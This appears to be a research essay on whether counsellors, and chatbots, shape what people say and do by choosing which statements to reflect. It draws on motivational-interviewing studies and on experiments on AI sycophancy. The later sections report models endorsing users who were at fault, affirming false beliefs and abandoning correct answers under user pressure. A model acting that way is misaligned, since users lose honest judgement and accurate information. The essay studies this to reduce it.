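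Researchers could separate these possibilities by randomly assigning clients to two forms of counselling that differ in which statements the counsellor reflects. The same counsellors would deliver both forms, with equal warmth and for the same length of time. Random assignment would make the groups similar, on average, in initial motivation and severity. The researchers would then need to follow the clients for months, because a counsellor might change what people say in the session without changing what they do afterwards.

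## Does the choice of what to reflect alter what people say and do?

A trial like that would test the case for selective reflection as a whole. Most researchers have tested parts of it, and the case depends on three claims that need separate evidence:

- After a counsellor reflects sustain talk, the client tends to produce more of it.
- A counsellor who sets out to shift the balance between change talk and sustain talk can do so.
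- Shifting the balance in this way changes what the client does after the session.

Each claim could be true without the next.

### What clients say next

Apodaca, Jackson and colleagues (2016), in *Which Individual Therapist Behaviors Elicit Client Change Talk and Sustain Talk*, studied the same 92 students whose sustain talk had predicted their later drinking. They divided the recordings into 29,673 utterances and looked at what students said immediately after each type of counsellor utterance. Change talk followed 37 per cent of simple reflections, and sustain talk followed 16 per cent. The percentages were the same for complex reflections, so adding meaning to what a student had said drew out no more change talk or sustain talk than restating it did.

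Reflections raised both kinds of talk. If the students' answers had not depended on what the counsellor had just done, change talk would have followed about 30 per cent of reflections and sustain talk about 12 per cent. The extra talk replaced remarks that had nothing to do with changing their drinking. But the balance between the two kinds stayed where it was. After simple reflections, students made 799 statements of change talk and 337 of sustain talk:

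799 ÷ (799 + 337) = 70 per cent change talk

The numbers expected by chance were 644 and 265, and the first is 71 per cent of the total. A counsellor who reflected more often would therefore have heard more about drinking, but reasons to cut down would not have made up a larger share of it.

This result provides little evidence about selective reflection, because Apodaca and colleagues used a version of the coding manual that did not distinguish reflections of arguments for change from reflections of arguments against it. The interview also included a discussion of the pros and cons of alcohol, so the counsellors heard plenty of reasons for drinking that they could reflect.

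The same pattern appears in longer treatment. In *Therapist and Client Discussions of Drinking and Coping*, Magill, Walthers and colleagues (2016) coded 484 sessions with 126 people from all three Project MATCH treatments. Their category "exploring" combined questions and reflections about change with assessment and goal setting. Exploring raised both change talk and sustain talk about drinking. Therapists who explored more skilfully also drew out more of both, although Magill and colleagues had expected them to draw out more change talk and less sustain talk. This last result is less certain because the raters agreed only moderately on who was skilful.

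By contrast, when therapists explained or advised, the odds that the client would talk about drinking at all fell by about half. Apodaca and colleagues found a similar pattern when therapists gave information. Change talk followed only 15 per cent of the time, and sustain talk 6 per cent.

### Reflections of each side

Researchers can test whether the choice of side matters only if they code which side is reflected. Dobber, Latour and colleagues (2020) did this in *Active Ingredients and Mechanisms of Change in Motivational Interviewing for Medication Adherence*, for 66 sessions with 14 patients in the Netherlands. All had schizophrenia or a related disorder and had recently relapsed after stopping antipsychotic medication. The target behaviour was taking the medication, so "it keeps me stable" was change talk and "it makes me tired and fat" was sustain talk.

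The table gives the probability that each kind of patient statement came directly after each kind of reflection. The last two columns show these probabilities multiplied by 20, which gives the expected number of statements of each kind directly after 20 such reflections.

| What the therapist reflected | Change talk next | Sustain talk next | Neutral next | Change talk after 20 | Sustain talk after 20 |
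|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons to take the medication | .74 | .02 | .24 | 14.8 | 0.4 |
| Reasons not to take it | .05 | .67 | .29 | 1.0 | 13.4 |
| Both sides | .29 | .24 | .47 | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| Neither side | .01 | .01 | .98 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The footnotes to the original table swap the definitions of change talk and sustain talk, but Dobber and colleagues make the correct meanings clear in their text.

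Twenty reflections of reasons to take the medication would elicit about 15 statements for taking it and almost none against, while twenty reflections of reasons not to take it would elicit about one for and 13 against. Change talk would make up 97% of the statements in the first case and 7% in the second. Real patients would run out of things to say well before the twentieth reflection, so the totals are only an illustration, but the contrast is far larger than any in the student study.

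An even-handed therapist with 20 reflections to make could reflect each side ten times or make all 20 double-sided. Reflecting each side ten times would bring 7.9 statements for the medication and 6.9 against, or 53 per cent change talk. Twenty double-sided reflections would bring 5.8 and 4.8, or 55 per cent. Both leave the talk close to balanced, as Miller would predict, but the patients said less about the medication after double-sided reflections because nearly half of their replies were neutral. Dobber and colleagues did not separate double-sided reflections by which half came last, so their figures can't test SAMHSA's advice to finish on the reasons to change.

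Guides to motivational interviewing give examples in which a counsellor plainly reflects a reason not to change and the client responds by arguing for change. In these sessions, that happened one time in 20. Patients whose therapist reflected a reason not to take the medication usually agreed or added another reason. A counsellor usually won't see an immediate reversal, though these patients may have changed their minds later in the session.

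A later study found the same pattern with different clients. Gosens, de Jonge and colleagues (2026), in *The Language of Change Among Individuals With Mild Intellectual Disability*, coded 35 sessions with four people in treatment for alcohol or cannabis problems. Change talk followed 37 per cent of reflections of change talk, compared with about 10 per cent expected by chance. Sustain talk followed 31 per cent of reflections of sustain talk, compared with about 6 per cent expected by chance. These probabilities are roughly half those in the schizophrenia study and come from only four people. Gosens and colleagues cite three earlier studies with the same result. Apodaca and colleagues also cite one of these, by Barnett and colleagues in 2014, and conclude that the side a counsellor reflects probably determines which kind of talk the client responds with.

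Questions showed much the same pattern as reflections in both Dutch studies. Clients responded to questions about both sides at once with roughly twice as much change talk as sustain talk, perhaps partly out of politeness to the therapist.

### Affirmations

In the student study, affirmations were the only counsellor behaviour that both raised change talk and lowered sustain talk. An affirmation is a compliment, such as "You're a very resourceful person". Change talk followed 40 per cent of affirmations, and sustain talk followed 5 per cent. If the finding is sound, a counsellor could shift the balance towards change talk without deciding which of the client's reasons to repeat.

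This finding rests on small numbers. Students replied to affirmations with eight statements of sustain talk, when about 18 would be expected by chance. Apodaca and colleagues also suggest that an affirmation usually praises something the client has said or done in favour of change. If so, an affirmation is in effect a reflection of change talk.

Other studies agree more about sustain talk than about change talk. Magill and colleagues grouped affirmations with empathy and remarks about the client's control over the decision, and found that these behaviours together raised change talk about drinking and lowered sustain talk. Gosens and colleagues found that a similar group of behaviours came before sustain talk about half as often as expected, but made no difference to change talk. Dobber and colleagues had expected such remarks to draw out change talk, but patients replied neutrally nine times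 out of ten. Each study combined affirmations with other behaviours, so none shows the effect of affirmations alone.

### How much of this is the counsellor's doing?

The Dutch probabilities almost certainly exaggerate the counsellor's influence. A counsellor can only reflect a reason to drink after the client has given one, and people who have just given one reason often give another. Suppose that clients who give one reason to drink go on to give another 60 per cent of the time, whether the counsellor reflects the first or only nods. Sustain talk would then follow 60 per cent of the counsellor's reflections of sustain talk, even though the reflections had no effect.

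The last row of the table shows how strongly people keep to a subject. When the therapist reflected something unrelated to medication, the patient's next remark was also unrelated to medication 98 per cent of the time. This is weak evidence that the reflection suppressed the patient's views on antipsychotics.

A fairer comparison would look only at occasions when a client gave a reason to drink, and compare what followed a reflection with what followed other responses. The published tables don't allow this, because they sort clients' replies by what the counsellor said, not by what the client had said before that. The closest figures are for murmurs such as "mm-hmm" in the student study. Change talk followed 32 per cent of these and sustain talk 10 per cent, which is about what chance would produce. But these figures don't account for what the student had said before the murmur either.

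Simple agreement can also count as change talk. In an example from Gosens and colleagues, a therapist tells a client that the client wants to stop smoking weed completely. The client answers "Yes", and the coders record a statement of desire to change. By the same rule, a user who answered "yes" to "Drinking is ruining your sleep" would add a statement of change talk without telling the model anything new. Jos Dobber helped train Gosens's coders, and both teams used the same coding manual, so the schizophrenia figures probably include such answers too.

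An exchange from the schizophrenia study shows this with a double-sided reflection. The therapist says that the patient is concerned about the medication's long-term effects, and she replies, "They are." He adds that it is also obvious to her that medication protects her, and she replies, "It is." After accepting each half, she goes on, "Apparently, I do need medication after all", and adds that she thinks so. This last remark is the kind Miller had in mind because she reached the conclusion herself, but a count would weight it the same as "It is."

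These studies all measure only the client's next statement. Miller and Rogers would both expect a client to give more reasons to drink right after the counselor accepts the first ones. They disagree about what happens ten minutes later, or in the next session, so we can't tell from these studies who is right.

Several teams have found, in different groups of clients, that sustain talk follows reflections of sustain talk. This pattern is well supported, but experiments are a better guide to how often the reflection causes the sustain talk.

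### Shifting the balance on purpose

The oldest relevant experiment, which Miller and Rose cite for the link between counsellors' style and clients' talk, is reported in *Enhancing Motivation for Change in Problem Drinking*. Miller, Benefield and Tonigan (1993) randomly assigned 42 problem drinkers to three groups. Two groups had their drinking assessed and then heard the results, either from a counsellor who confronted them or from one who listened in the style of Rogers. The third group went on a waiting list. Clients resisted significantly more when the counsellor confronted them.

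Clients were randomly assigned to a counselling style, so their initial motivation is unlikely to explain the result. The experiment shows that a counsellor can provoke arguments against change. But because confrontational and listening counsellors differ in tone, warmth and many other ways, it doesn't show that choosing between two accurate reflections has any effect.

*Chasing change talk* (Glynn and Moyers, 2010) came closer to testing the choice of what to reflect. Nine graduate students in clinical psychology, acting as clinicians, talked with 47 undergraduates who had concerns about their drinking. In each conversation, the clinician alternated between two approaches. In one, the clinician drew out change talk and responded in ways meant to encourage more of it. In the other, the clinician gave change talk no special encouragement and carried out a functional analysis, a standard behaviour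 therapy procedure that explores what leads up to drinking and what follows from it.

The percentage of change talk was higher when clinicians were drawing it out. Glynn and Moyers report an effect size of 1.19, and psychologists usually call anything above 0.8 large. The test statistic offers another way to picture the result. Dividing it by the square root of the number of students gives the average rise relative to how much the rise varied from student to student:

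6.561 ÷ √47 = 0.96

If the students' individual changes follow a bell curve, about five out of six argued for change more when the clinician was encouraging it.

This experiment is the best evidence that counsellors can deliberately shift the balance between change talk and sustain talk. Each student served as their own comparison, so differences in motivation or severity between students can't explain the result. Alternating twice between the two approaches also makes it unlikely that students just became more open to change as the conversation went on. But the approaches differ in the questions counsellors ask as well as in how they respond. A functional analysis asks what a person gets from drinking, which invites sustain talk, so part of the gap may come from more sustain talk in that condition rather than more change talk in the other. We therefore can't tell from this experiment how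 much of the effect came from reflections.

The design also raises doubt about whether the students' attitudes changed. Alternating conditions give a clear result only if talk falls back when the clinician stops encouraging it. If the students had talked themselves into a new attitude in the first few minutes, some of it should have carried over into the functional analysis and narrowed the gap. A large gap suggests that much of what they said depended on what the clinician was encouraging at that moment.

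Moyers's research centre, CASAA, then planned to test whether ordinary clinicians could learn to do this. In *Project ELICIT*, the centre notes that nearly all training in motivational interviewing covers empathy, while attention to client language varies a great deal. It would randomly assign 140 clinicians to the usual training, either alone or with added practice in recognising, eliciting and reinforcing change talk. Coders would then examine the clinicians' sessions with real clients. CASAA predicted that effective training would produce observable increases in change talk and commitment.

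Moyers, Houck and colleagues (2017) reported a trial of this comparison in *A Randomized Controlled Trial to Influence Client Language in Substance Use Disorder Treatment*. Clients whose counsellors had the added training produced less sustain talk than other clients, but not more change talk. The centre had predicted more change talk, so the training failed at its main task. It may still have been useful, because sustain talk predicts later drinking better than change talk does.

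One possible explanation for this result is that a counsellor can stop asking for reasons to drink as soon as she notices she is doing it, while drawing out reasons to quit depends on the client having some and wanting to discuss them. Clients in treatment for addiction may already be giving most of the reasons they have. If this is right, a listener would have more influence by not encouraging sustain talk than by trying to draw out change talk.

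Turning away from sustain talk can go wrong, however. One patient in the schizophrenia study said he would stop taking his medication once he had a job, because it made him tired and fat. The therapist reminded him that he had earlier said taking it was no problem, and that his mother thought it very important. The patient ended by saying that once he had his own home, nobody could comment on it. Dobber and colleagues observed that therapists tended to argue like this when patients said they meant to stop soon. The therapist avoided dwelling on the patient's reasons, but in doing so sided with his mother.

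### From what people say to what they do

In the randomised 1993 experiment, the two styles produced different amounts of resistance in what people said, but no detectable difference in their overall effect on drinking. With 42 people divided among three groups, only a very large difference in drinking would have shown up.

The study may be better known for finding that the more a counsellor confronted a client, the more that client was drinking a year later. The correlation was .65, which would account for 42 per cent of the variation in drinking, far more than any link in the meta-analyses. But the researchers did not randomly assign the number of confrontations within each style, so counsellors may have confronted the heaviest or most stubborn drinkers most. The researchers had also examined several counsellor behaviours before singling out this one. And the finding concerns confrontation,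 which is nearly the opposite of quietly reflecting a statement such as "Drinking is the only thing that gets you through Sunday night."

A 2012 pilot trial tested steering more directly. Jon Morgenstern and colleagues randomly assigned 89 problem drinkers to motivational interviewing, to a version that kept its empathy and respect but left out the parts that steer clients toward change, or to a group that tried to change without therapy. All three groups cut their drinking by about the same amount over eight weeks. This is evidence against a large effect of either steering or warmth, since people with no therapist did as well. The result may mean only that people who volunteer for such a trial are ready to drink less.

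Measuring people's drinking can also hide the effect of counselling. Recovery Research Institute's *Testing the active ingredients of motivational interviewing to reduce alcohol use* describes a trial of the method's components in which participants completed 28 days of surveys about their drinking. Paying daily attention to a habit may change it. If the surveys lower everyone's drinking, the counselling has less room to reduce it further.

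A rough calculation shows what would be at stake if both links were causal. Suppose that a counsellor takes five reflections of reasons against change and reflects reasons for change instead. On the figures from the schizophrenia study, the client would produce fewer statements of sustain talk:

5 × (.67 − .02) = 3.25 fewer

Among the heavy-drinking young men in the Swiss trial, each extra statement of sustain talk was associated with about a quarter of a drink more per week. At that rate, 3.25 fewer statements would mean about 0.8 fewer drinks a week. That would be a worthwhile result from five sentences, but the calculation combines data from Dutch patients discussing antipsychotics and Swiss conscripts discussing alcohol, and it treats every association as causal. The figure is therefore closer to an upper limit than to an estimate.

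In *Within-Session Communication Patterns Predict Alcohol Treatment Outcomes* (2015), Houck and Moyers used 118 recorded Project MATCH sessions in which Moyers's team had coded the statements in order. They reported that the way counsellors' and clients' statements followed one another predicted how much clients drank. Their approach improves on counting sustain talk because it treats the exchange between counsellor and client as the possible cause.

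The result is still an association, because a reluctant client may give the counsellor little to reflect except reasons to drink. It also comes from the same conversations as the 2009 analysis of the whole chain from counsellor behaviour to drinking, so the two results are not independent support.

The only direct evidence that reflecting sustain talk makes outcomes worse therefore comes from this set of 118 sessions. The indirect evidence is an inference from two findings, that sustain talk follows reflections of sustain talk and that people who produce more of it do worse. The inference fails if clients' existing intentions explain either finding, and a client's reluctance to change could explain both.

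Nobody appears to have replicated the direct link between reflecting sustain talk and later substance use. Gosens and colleagues, summarising earlier research in 2026, cited several studies connecting reflections with the client's next statement, and others connecting clients' talk with later substance use. They also cited a study connecting counsellors' speech with later use, but it examined behaviours that motivational interviewing forbids, such as confronting and warning. They cited no study that linked reflecting sustain talk with how much clients later used.

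Dobber and colleagues give a reason to expect the last step to be the hardest. In their study, therapists tried to elicit change talk 61 times and succeeded 60 times. The researchers saw signs that the patient was arguing himself into change on only 12 of those occasions, and they could not observe this process directly or connect it with whether patients later took their medication. Some of the change talk was hollow. When one therapist asked a patient why his doctor thought the medication was important, the patient said it was just for his illness. The therapist replied that this meant the medication helped him.

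A replication could use the hundreds of recorded sessions that researchers already have with known drinking outcomes. Since 2010, the coding manual has required coders to mark which side each reflection takes. Researchers could compare counsellors who reflected a client's reason to drink with counsellors who responded to one in some other way, and check whether the difference still predicted drinking among clients who had been equally reluctant at the start.

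## Do findings from therapy hold for people typing to a chatbot?

The clients in those recordings knew they were there to talk to a counsellor about a particular behaviour. A user who mentions Sunday nights to a chatbot may have opened it for help with a work email. They may want sympathy or advice about insomnia rather than a conversation about their drinking.

Research on change talk does not apply to much of what people type to a chatbot. The target behaviour is usually known before a counselling appointment begins, but a chatbot has to find out whether there is one.

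Counselling sessions also have a set length, so a counsellor with an hour can accept sustain talk for the first twenty minutes to build trust, then turn to change. A chatbot user may leave after one reply, so a model that puts off discussing sleep may never get back to it. Other users return every evening for months, and an influence too small to notice in one reply could build up over that time.

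Typing removes tone of voice. Chatbot users also know that no person is listening, so they have less reason than therapy clients to express good intentions out of politeness. Their change talk may be more sincere as a result, or it may mean less because nobody will hold them to it.

### Talk and later behaviour in typed conversations

Of these differences, typing is the easiest to isolate. Llanes, Amastae and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Computer-Mediated Versus Face-to-Face Motivational-Type Interviews on Participants’ Language*, randomly assigned 150 students with mixed feelings about cannabis either to talk to an interviewer in person or to exchange instant messages with one in the next room. Both interviews followed the same script, with equal numbers of questions about the benefits and drawbacks of cannabis.

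| | Face to face | Typed |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 12.6 minutes | 37.5 minutes |
| Average number of words | 2,011 | 1,016 |
| Average number of separate statements | 98 | 50 |
| Reasons against using cannabis (median) | 19 | 8 |
| Reasons for using it (median) | 21 | 13.5 |

Typed interviews took three times as long and produced half as much talk. The shares of change talk and sustain talk in what the students said did not differ significantly between the two formats. Reasons against using cannabis made up a slightly smaller share of the typed interviews, but this difference was no longer significant after Llanes and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons.

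Two months later, 112 students reported how often they had used cannabis. The strength of their commitment in the interview did not significantly predict use in either format. Stronger commitment tended to go with less use after face-to-face interviews and slightly more use after typed ones. This difference between formats was statistically significant, which suggests that typed commitments may predict behavior less well. The evidence is weak because each group had only about 55 people at follow-up.

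About a third of the students had never used cannabis, and the coders counted "I will not try marijuana" from one of them as change talk, although it favours no change. The result was similar without these students. More importantly, the interviewers deliberately stayed neutral, so the trial can't show whether selective reflection works in text.

In *Engagement With Motivational Interviewing and Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Components*, Mujcic, Linke and colleagues (2020) studied people who wrote about their drinking with no listener. These people used Down Your Drink in 2008, a website that asks questions about drinking and provides boxes for the answers. Among the 410 who answered at least one question, those who wrote any change talk averaged 12.3 change talk statements, and those who wrote any sustain talk averaged 4.1 sustain talk statements.

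This three-to-one ratio partly reflects what the website asked. Averaged over all 410 users, 6.8 of a user's 10.3 change talk statements were items on a list of the drawbacks of drinking, and 2.9 of 3.3 sustain talk statements were items on a list of its benefits. Still, people listed more than twice as many drawbacks as benefits with no interviewer to please, probably because they had come to the site to cut down.

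In the main analysis, a 10-percentage-point higher share of change talk was associated with drinking 1.7 fewer UK units of alcohol a week at three months. Because a few very heavy drinkers can distort such an analysis, Mujcic and colleagues repeated it with two methods that allow for them. The association was no longer significant with either method. The study also left out more than half of the people assigned to the website because they hadn't reported their drinking at three months.

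One measure, the number of high-risk situations a person listed, did predict lighter drinking in all three analyses. These are the times, places and feelings that tend to lead someone to drink. "Drinking is the only thing that gets me through Sunday night" names one, so it is both sustain talk and the kind of detail that went with drinking less. A model that skipped it to discuss sleep could miss something useful for making a plan. But only 113 people listed any high-risk situations, and they may have been more determined to begin with. Mujcic and colleagues also tested about twenty measures without specifying in advance which they expected to matter.

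Yokotani (2021), in *A Change Talk Model for Abstinence*, used a computer program to identify change talk and sustain talk in 1.63 million short texts from a Japanese online chat group for gamblers, which had no counsellor. Change talk made up 74 per cent of the two combined among the 267 members who had not gambled for at least three years, and 68 per cent among the other 1,625. The program labelled a post announcing a fifth day without gambling as change talk. People who have stopped gambling have more such days to announce, so abstinence may have produced the change talk.

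The program estimated that the two groups' texts were equally likely to be change talk, but that the abstinent members' texts were less likely to be sustain talk. This matches the face-to-face studies, in which sustain talk was the better predictor of later behaviour. The program may be less reliable than its 94 per cent test score suggests, because its training material included up to 51 near-identical versions of the same example sentence, and some of them may have ended up in the test.

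### When a chatbot takes the user's side

None of these three studies used a machine that replied to what people wrote. Most experiments that do are about sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or validate users more than is accurate or good for them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared replies that endorsed a user's behaviour in a conflict with replies that disapproved of it.

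In two of their experiments, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dilemma adapted from a Reddit forum and read one reply. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. The table compares participants who received endorsing replies with those who received disapproving ones.

| Experiment | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
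|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like style (804 people) | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI (801 people) | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Own conflict, live chat (800 people) | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict. Three quarters of those who received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with half of those who received endorsement. Neither a warm style nor the label significantly changed these effects. People trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much. Knowing that the listener is a machine therefore seems to offer users little protection.

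These experiments can't separate the effect of endorsement from the effect of disapproval, because no group received a neutral reply. Some of the gap may exist because criticism made people more contrite. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included a neutral chatbot, which offered several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. In a study of 1,099 people, one conversation with an affirming chatbot did not make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one. Blame and willingness to apologise are different measures, so the results don't contradict each other, but they suggest that endorsement may do less harm than the table implies.

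Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks, which gives some evidence about what happens when conversations have no natural end. Those assigned to a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about topics such as ending a friendship, neglecting sleep or unhealthy ways of coping. Users of the affirming chatbot felt more understood than users of the neutral one, and expressed stronger intentions to act on its advice. They became nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as friends and family, and were slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

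They were no more certain of their views than users of the neutral chatbot, and their certainty did not grow over the three weeks. We might have expected it to grow if voicing a justification to an approving listener strengthens it. But people could choose a new topic each time and the chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations, so few of them may have repeated the same justification often enough to strengthen it.

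### Reflecting a view and agreeing with it

Suppose a user writes, "I told my sister she couldn't bring her boyfriend to my wedding. She turns everything into her own show." If the user wants to make up with her sister, the second sentence is sustain talk because it is a reason not to apologise. A model could respond in several ways.

| Reply | What it does |
|---|---|
| "You feel that your sister turns everything into her own show." | Reflects the view and marks it as the user's |
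| "Your sister turns everything into her own show." | Reflects the view in the user's own terms |
| "It makes sense that you were fed up." | Validates the feeling |
| "You were right to keep him away." | Endorses the action |

Only the last reply resembles the endorsing replies that Cheng and colleagues tested, but it and a one-sided reflection both leave out half of the story. The Sunday-only reply omits the user's sleep, and Cheng and colleagues found that endorsing replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often than disapproving replies did. If these omissions cause the harm, the experiments also give reason to be wary of one-sided reflection.

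But endorsement also adds a verdict, and the verdict probably matters more. In the imagined conflicts, participants read the reply before they had written anything, so it did not work by first getting them to justify themselves. The effects were larger there than in the live chat, where people argued their own case. Participants who thought the adviser more objective were also affected more, which makes sense if they treated the reply as a judgement. Miller's theory, by contrast, is about people being persuaded by what they say themselves.

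Debates with chatbots also suggest that a chatbot's words can influence users more than their own words do. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), people who argued for their own political opinion against an AI softened their view, although self-perception theory predicts that defending it would strengthen it. People who argued against their own opinion seemed discouraged from reconsidering it when the AI defended that opinion well. These chatbots supplied arguments, which a purely reflective listener would not do, but a model that reflects a user's words and then adds three paragraphs of advice is more like them than like Miller's counsellor.

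Agreement doesn't always entrench opinions either. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) compared a chatbot that represented the user's own political side and agreed with the user with chatbots that disagreed, represented the other side, or did both. The other chatbots reduced hostility between the two sides, but did not make people's positions on the issues less polarised.

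Reflecting and agreeing are therefore different acts, but users may not always tell them apart. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took "neutral" replies as implicit approval. The second reply to the bride shows how this could happen, because it states her opinion of her sister as a fact. It is an ordinary reflection, but under the judging instructions in *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026), sympathetically adopting a user's framing of a conflict counts as a form of taking their side. Validating the user's feelings does not by itself count as affirming what they did.

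Chatbots also tend to reflect and validate at once. *Generative Confidants* (2026) examined transcripts of people seeking emotional support and found that the AI often reflected a negative feeling and then called it "completely normal" or "totally understandable". *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) codes the description of someone's situation as paraphrasing and the approving phrase before it as validation, so researchers could count the two separately.

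Standard measures can fail to distinguish acknowledging someone's perspective from agreeing with them. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026), Isley, Gaebler and colleagues had a model rewrite Reddit comments that told a poster they were in the wrong, so that the comments also acknowledged the poster's perspective. The verdict stayed the same in 98 per cent of cases, but standard measures rated the rewritten comments as more sycophantic. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) reports that models trained to be empathetic endorsed users who were at fault more often. A standard validation score did not rise, because it already counted warm replies as validating even when they told users they were at fault.

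Isley and colleagues then asked 200 people to compare original and rewritten replies. Participants preferred the rewritten replies and thought the poster would be more likely to listen to them, even when they believed the poster was in the wrong. This supports reflecting a justification before disagreeing with it, but the study measured what onlookers expected rather than what posters would do.

Acknowledging a user's view can also lead a model to agree with it. Isley and colleagues presented conflicts to models both from the user's side and in the third person, and scored how far the verdict moved, with 0.5 meaning no net shift toward the user. When they told Claude Sonnet 5 to be more receptive, its score rose from 0.47 to 0.56. When the model instead wrote its answer first and then revised only the manner, the score was 0.48. Perhaps a model should settle its own answer before reflecting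 a user's view, at least when that answer can be right or wrong.

### Statements that are neither change talk nor sustain talk

Much of what users say isn't an argument for or against change, so a model that sorted every message into change talk and sustain talk would mislabel some statements and respond poorly to others.

A user may make a false factual claim, such as that alcohol gives people deeper sleep. If the goal is to drink less, a counsellor could code this as sustain talk, reflect it once and decline to argue. But studies of change talk measured how much people drank, not whether they left with false beliefs, so they give no reason for a model to leave the error uncorrected. The model can reflect the experience behind the claim, such as falling asleep faster after a drink, and then correct the claim. Isley and colleagues cite research in which training models to be warmer made them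 more likely to affirm users' mistaken beliefs, so a sympathetic reply should still make the correction clear.

**Delusional beliefs.** The schizophrenia study examined what patients said about their medication, so it doesn't show how a model should answer someone who believes that the neighbours are sending them messages through the radio. The usual form of a reflection is risky because "Your neighbours are sending you messages" asserts the belief. A complex reflection is worse, since the meaning it adds could help the user elaborate the delusion.

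*What Users Cannot See* (2026) includes a scoring guide that gives higher scores to replies that validate a person's feelings while staying neutral about facts and blame. A model following it could reply, "That sounds frightening", and ask whether the user is safe and has someone to talk to. This avoids confirming the belief, but the guide is not evidence that such a reply helps. Neutrality may also be too weak if the user is about to confront the neighbours.

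**Suicidal thoughts.** Someone could define staying alive as the target behaviour and code "everyone would be better off without me" as sustain talk. A model following the advice to give sustain talk little attention would then pass over the most important sentence in the message. The research on drinking doesn't justify that, because it didn't examine whether suicidal people are safer when a listener changes the subject.

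When a user may be suicidal, the model should acknowledge their pain, ask directly whether they are thinking of killing themselves and whether they are in immediate danger, and help them reach emergency or crisis support. A reflection can show understanding, but is not enough by itself. An amplified reflection, which overstates what the person said, would be reckless. Cheng and colleagues mention cases that link sycophantic chatbots to self-harm and suicide, but their experiments concerned conflicts between people and didn't test how to respond to a suicidal user.

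A widower who writes that he still lays the table for two has not asked to change anything. Treating the habit as a problem would impose a goal on him, and looking for reasons to stop would probably feel cruel. Rogers's way of listening suits him better because it doesn't require a goal. The research on change talk doesn't show that talking about a loss prolongs grief, so a model has no reason to steer him away from the subject.

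The three-week study raises a concern about users who come back every night. Users of the affirming chatbot felt increasingly understood by it, but they felt no more understood by other people than users of the neutral chatbot did. The conversations in the study were about personal dilemmas rather than bereavement, so the result is a reason to ask who else he can talk to, but not to withhold comfort.

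When a user says "You keep bringing up my drinking," the complaint is about the conversation, not about whether to drink. A model that codes it as sustain talk may steer harder, which is what the user objected to. Clients argue more when counsellors confront them, so the sensible reply is to admit the mistake and ask what the user would rather discuss.

A complaint that an answer is wrong needs different treatment. Isley and colleagues cite several studies in which models abandoned their positions under pressure from users. The model should reflect what the user thinks is wrong, check the answer again, and change it only if the user has a point.

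When a user is choosing between two cities and neither is better, agreeing with the one they favour doesn't contradict a fact or excuse a wrong. Cheng and colleagues measured harms in conflicts where other people thought the user was to blame, so their findings don't apply here. Reflecting only the user's reasons for one city could still sway the decision, so a model with no reason to prefer either should reflect the reasons for both.

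Choices of this kind may also be more common than they seem. Isley and colleagues showed participants conflicts in which both the top Reddit comment and the original reply had found the poster at fault. Participants judged that the poster was not in the wrong 27 per cent of the time. Before deciding that the bride owes her sister an apology, a model could ask what happened when she told her about the boyfriend.

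## Can language models be trained to reflect selectively?

A developer could get a model to ask the bride that question by adding one line to its instructions. Selective reflection is harder because the model has to work out which parts of a message favour the user's goal, decide how much attention each deserves, and restate them without inventing anything. Prompted models can already do much of this, and several teams have trained models on closely related skills. It is much less clear whether the training helps users, because most of the tests used language models as the clients.

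### What models do now

In *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models*, Jha, Shivaprakash and colleagues (2026) tested ten models from mid-2025 or earlier as motivational interviewers. All ten rewrote the counsellor's side of 96 transcripts the researchers had prepared. The best three then did the same for 34 recorded sessions from an addiction clinic in Bengaluru, India. The clients' words stayed fixed, so no client responded to what a model wrote.

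The models' instructions already included a mild form of selective reflection. Jha and colleagues told the models to highlight change talk in summaries, but not to sound insincere by ignoring sustain talk. The instructions also listed rising change talk and falling sustain talk among the signs of a successful session.

On the clinic sessions, all three models reached the usual thresholds for good practice. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first on 26 of the 34 sessions, and the psychiatrist who had conducted them ranked first on 7. The scoring may explain part of this gap. The psychiatrist's typical reply was 7 words long, while the models' typical replies were 27 to 46 words long. Jha and colleagues point out that "yeah" is sometimes more helpful than a complex reflection, but it earns no credit under the scoring manual.

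The models also averaged more than 4 out of 5 on the ratings for cultivating change talk and softening sustain talk, which suggests that they favoured change talk. But the manual's counts of reflections don't distinguish between reflections of change talk and sustain talk, so the scores can't show how often the models did this by choosing what to reflect. They may have done so in one excerpt, where a client whose father drank heavily in the mornings says that drinking at seven or eight in the evening is fine, but not at half past eight in the morning. None of the three models repeated that evening drinking was fine, although one mentioned the client's strong feelings about when drinking is acceptable. Gemini replied that his father had gone way over the line.

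However, experts who rated CAMI, the counselling agent that searches a tree of topics, told Yang and colleagues that it consistently reflected the positive aspects of the client's problem behaviour. This suggests that CAMI tended to reflect sustain talk.

A developer could find out with little effort whether a particular model favors reasons to change or reasons not to. They would write a few hundred messages that each contain one reason of each kind, in both orders, and send them to the model without special instructions. They would then count how often the model reflects each side, puts it last and asks about it.

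### From message to reflection

A system that reflects selectively has four jobs, though a single model may do them all at once:

1. Split the message into statements and label each as change talk, sustain talk or neither, given the user's goal.
2. Choose which statements to reflect, and in what order.
3. Write the reflection.
4. Check that the user said, or clearly meant, everything the reflection attributes to them.

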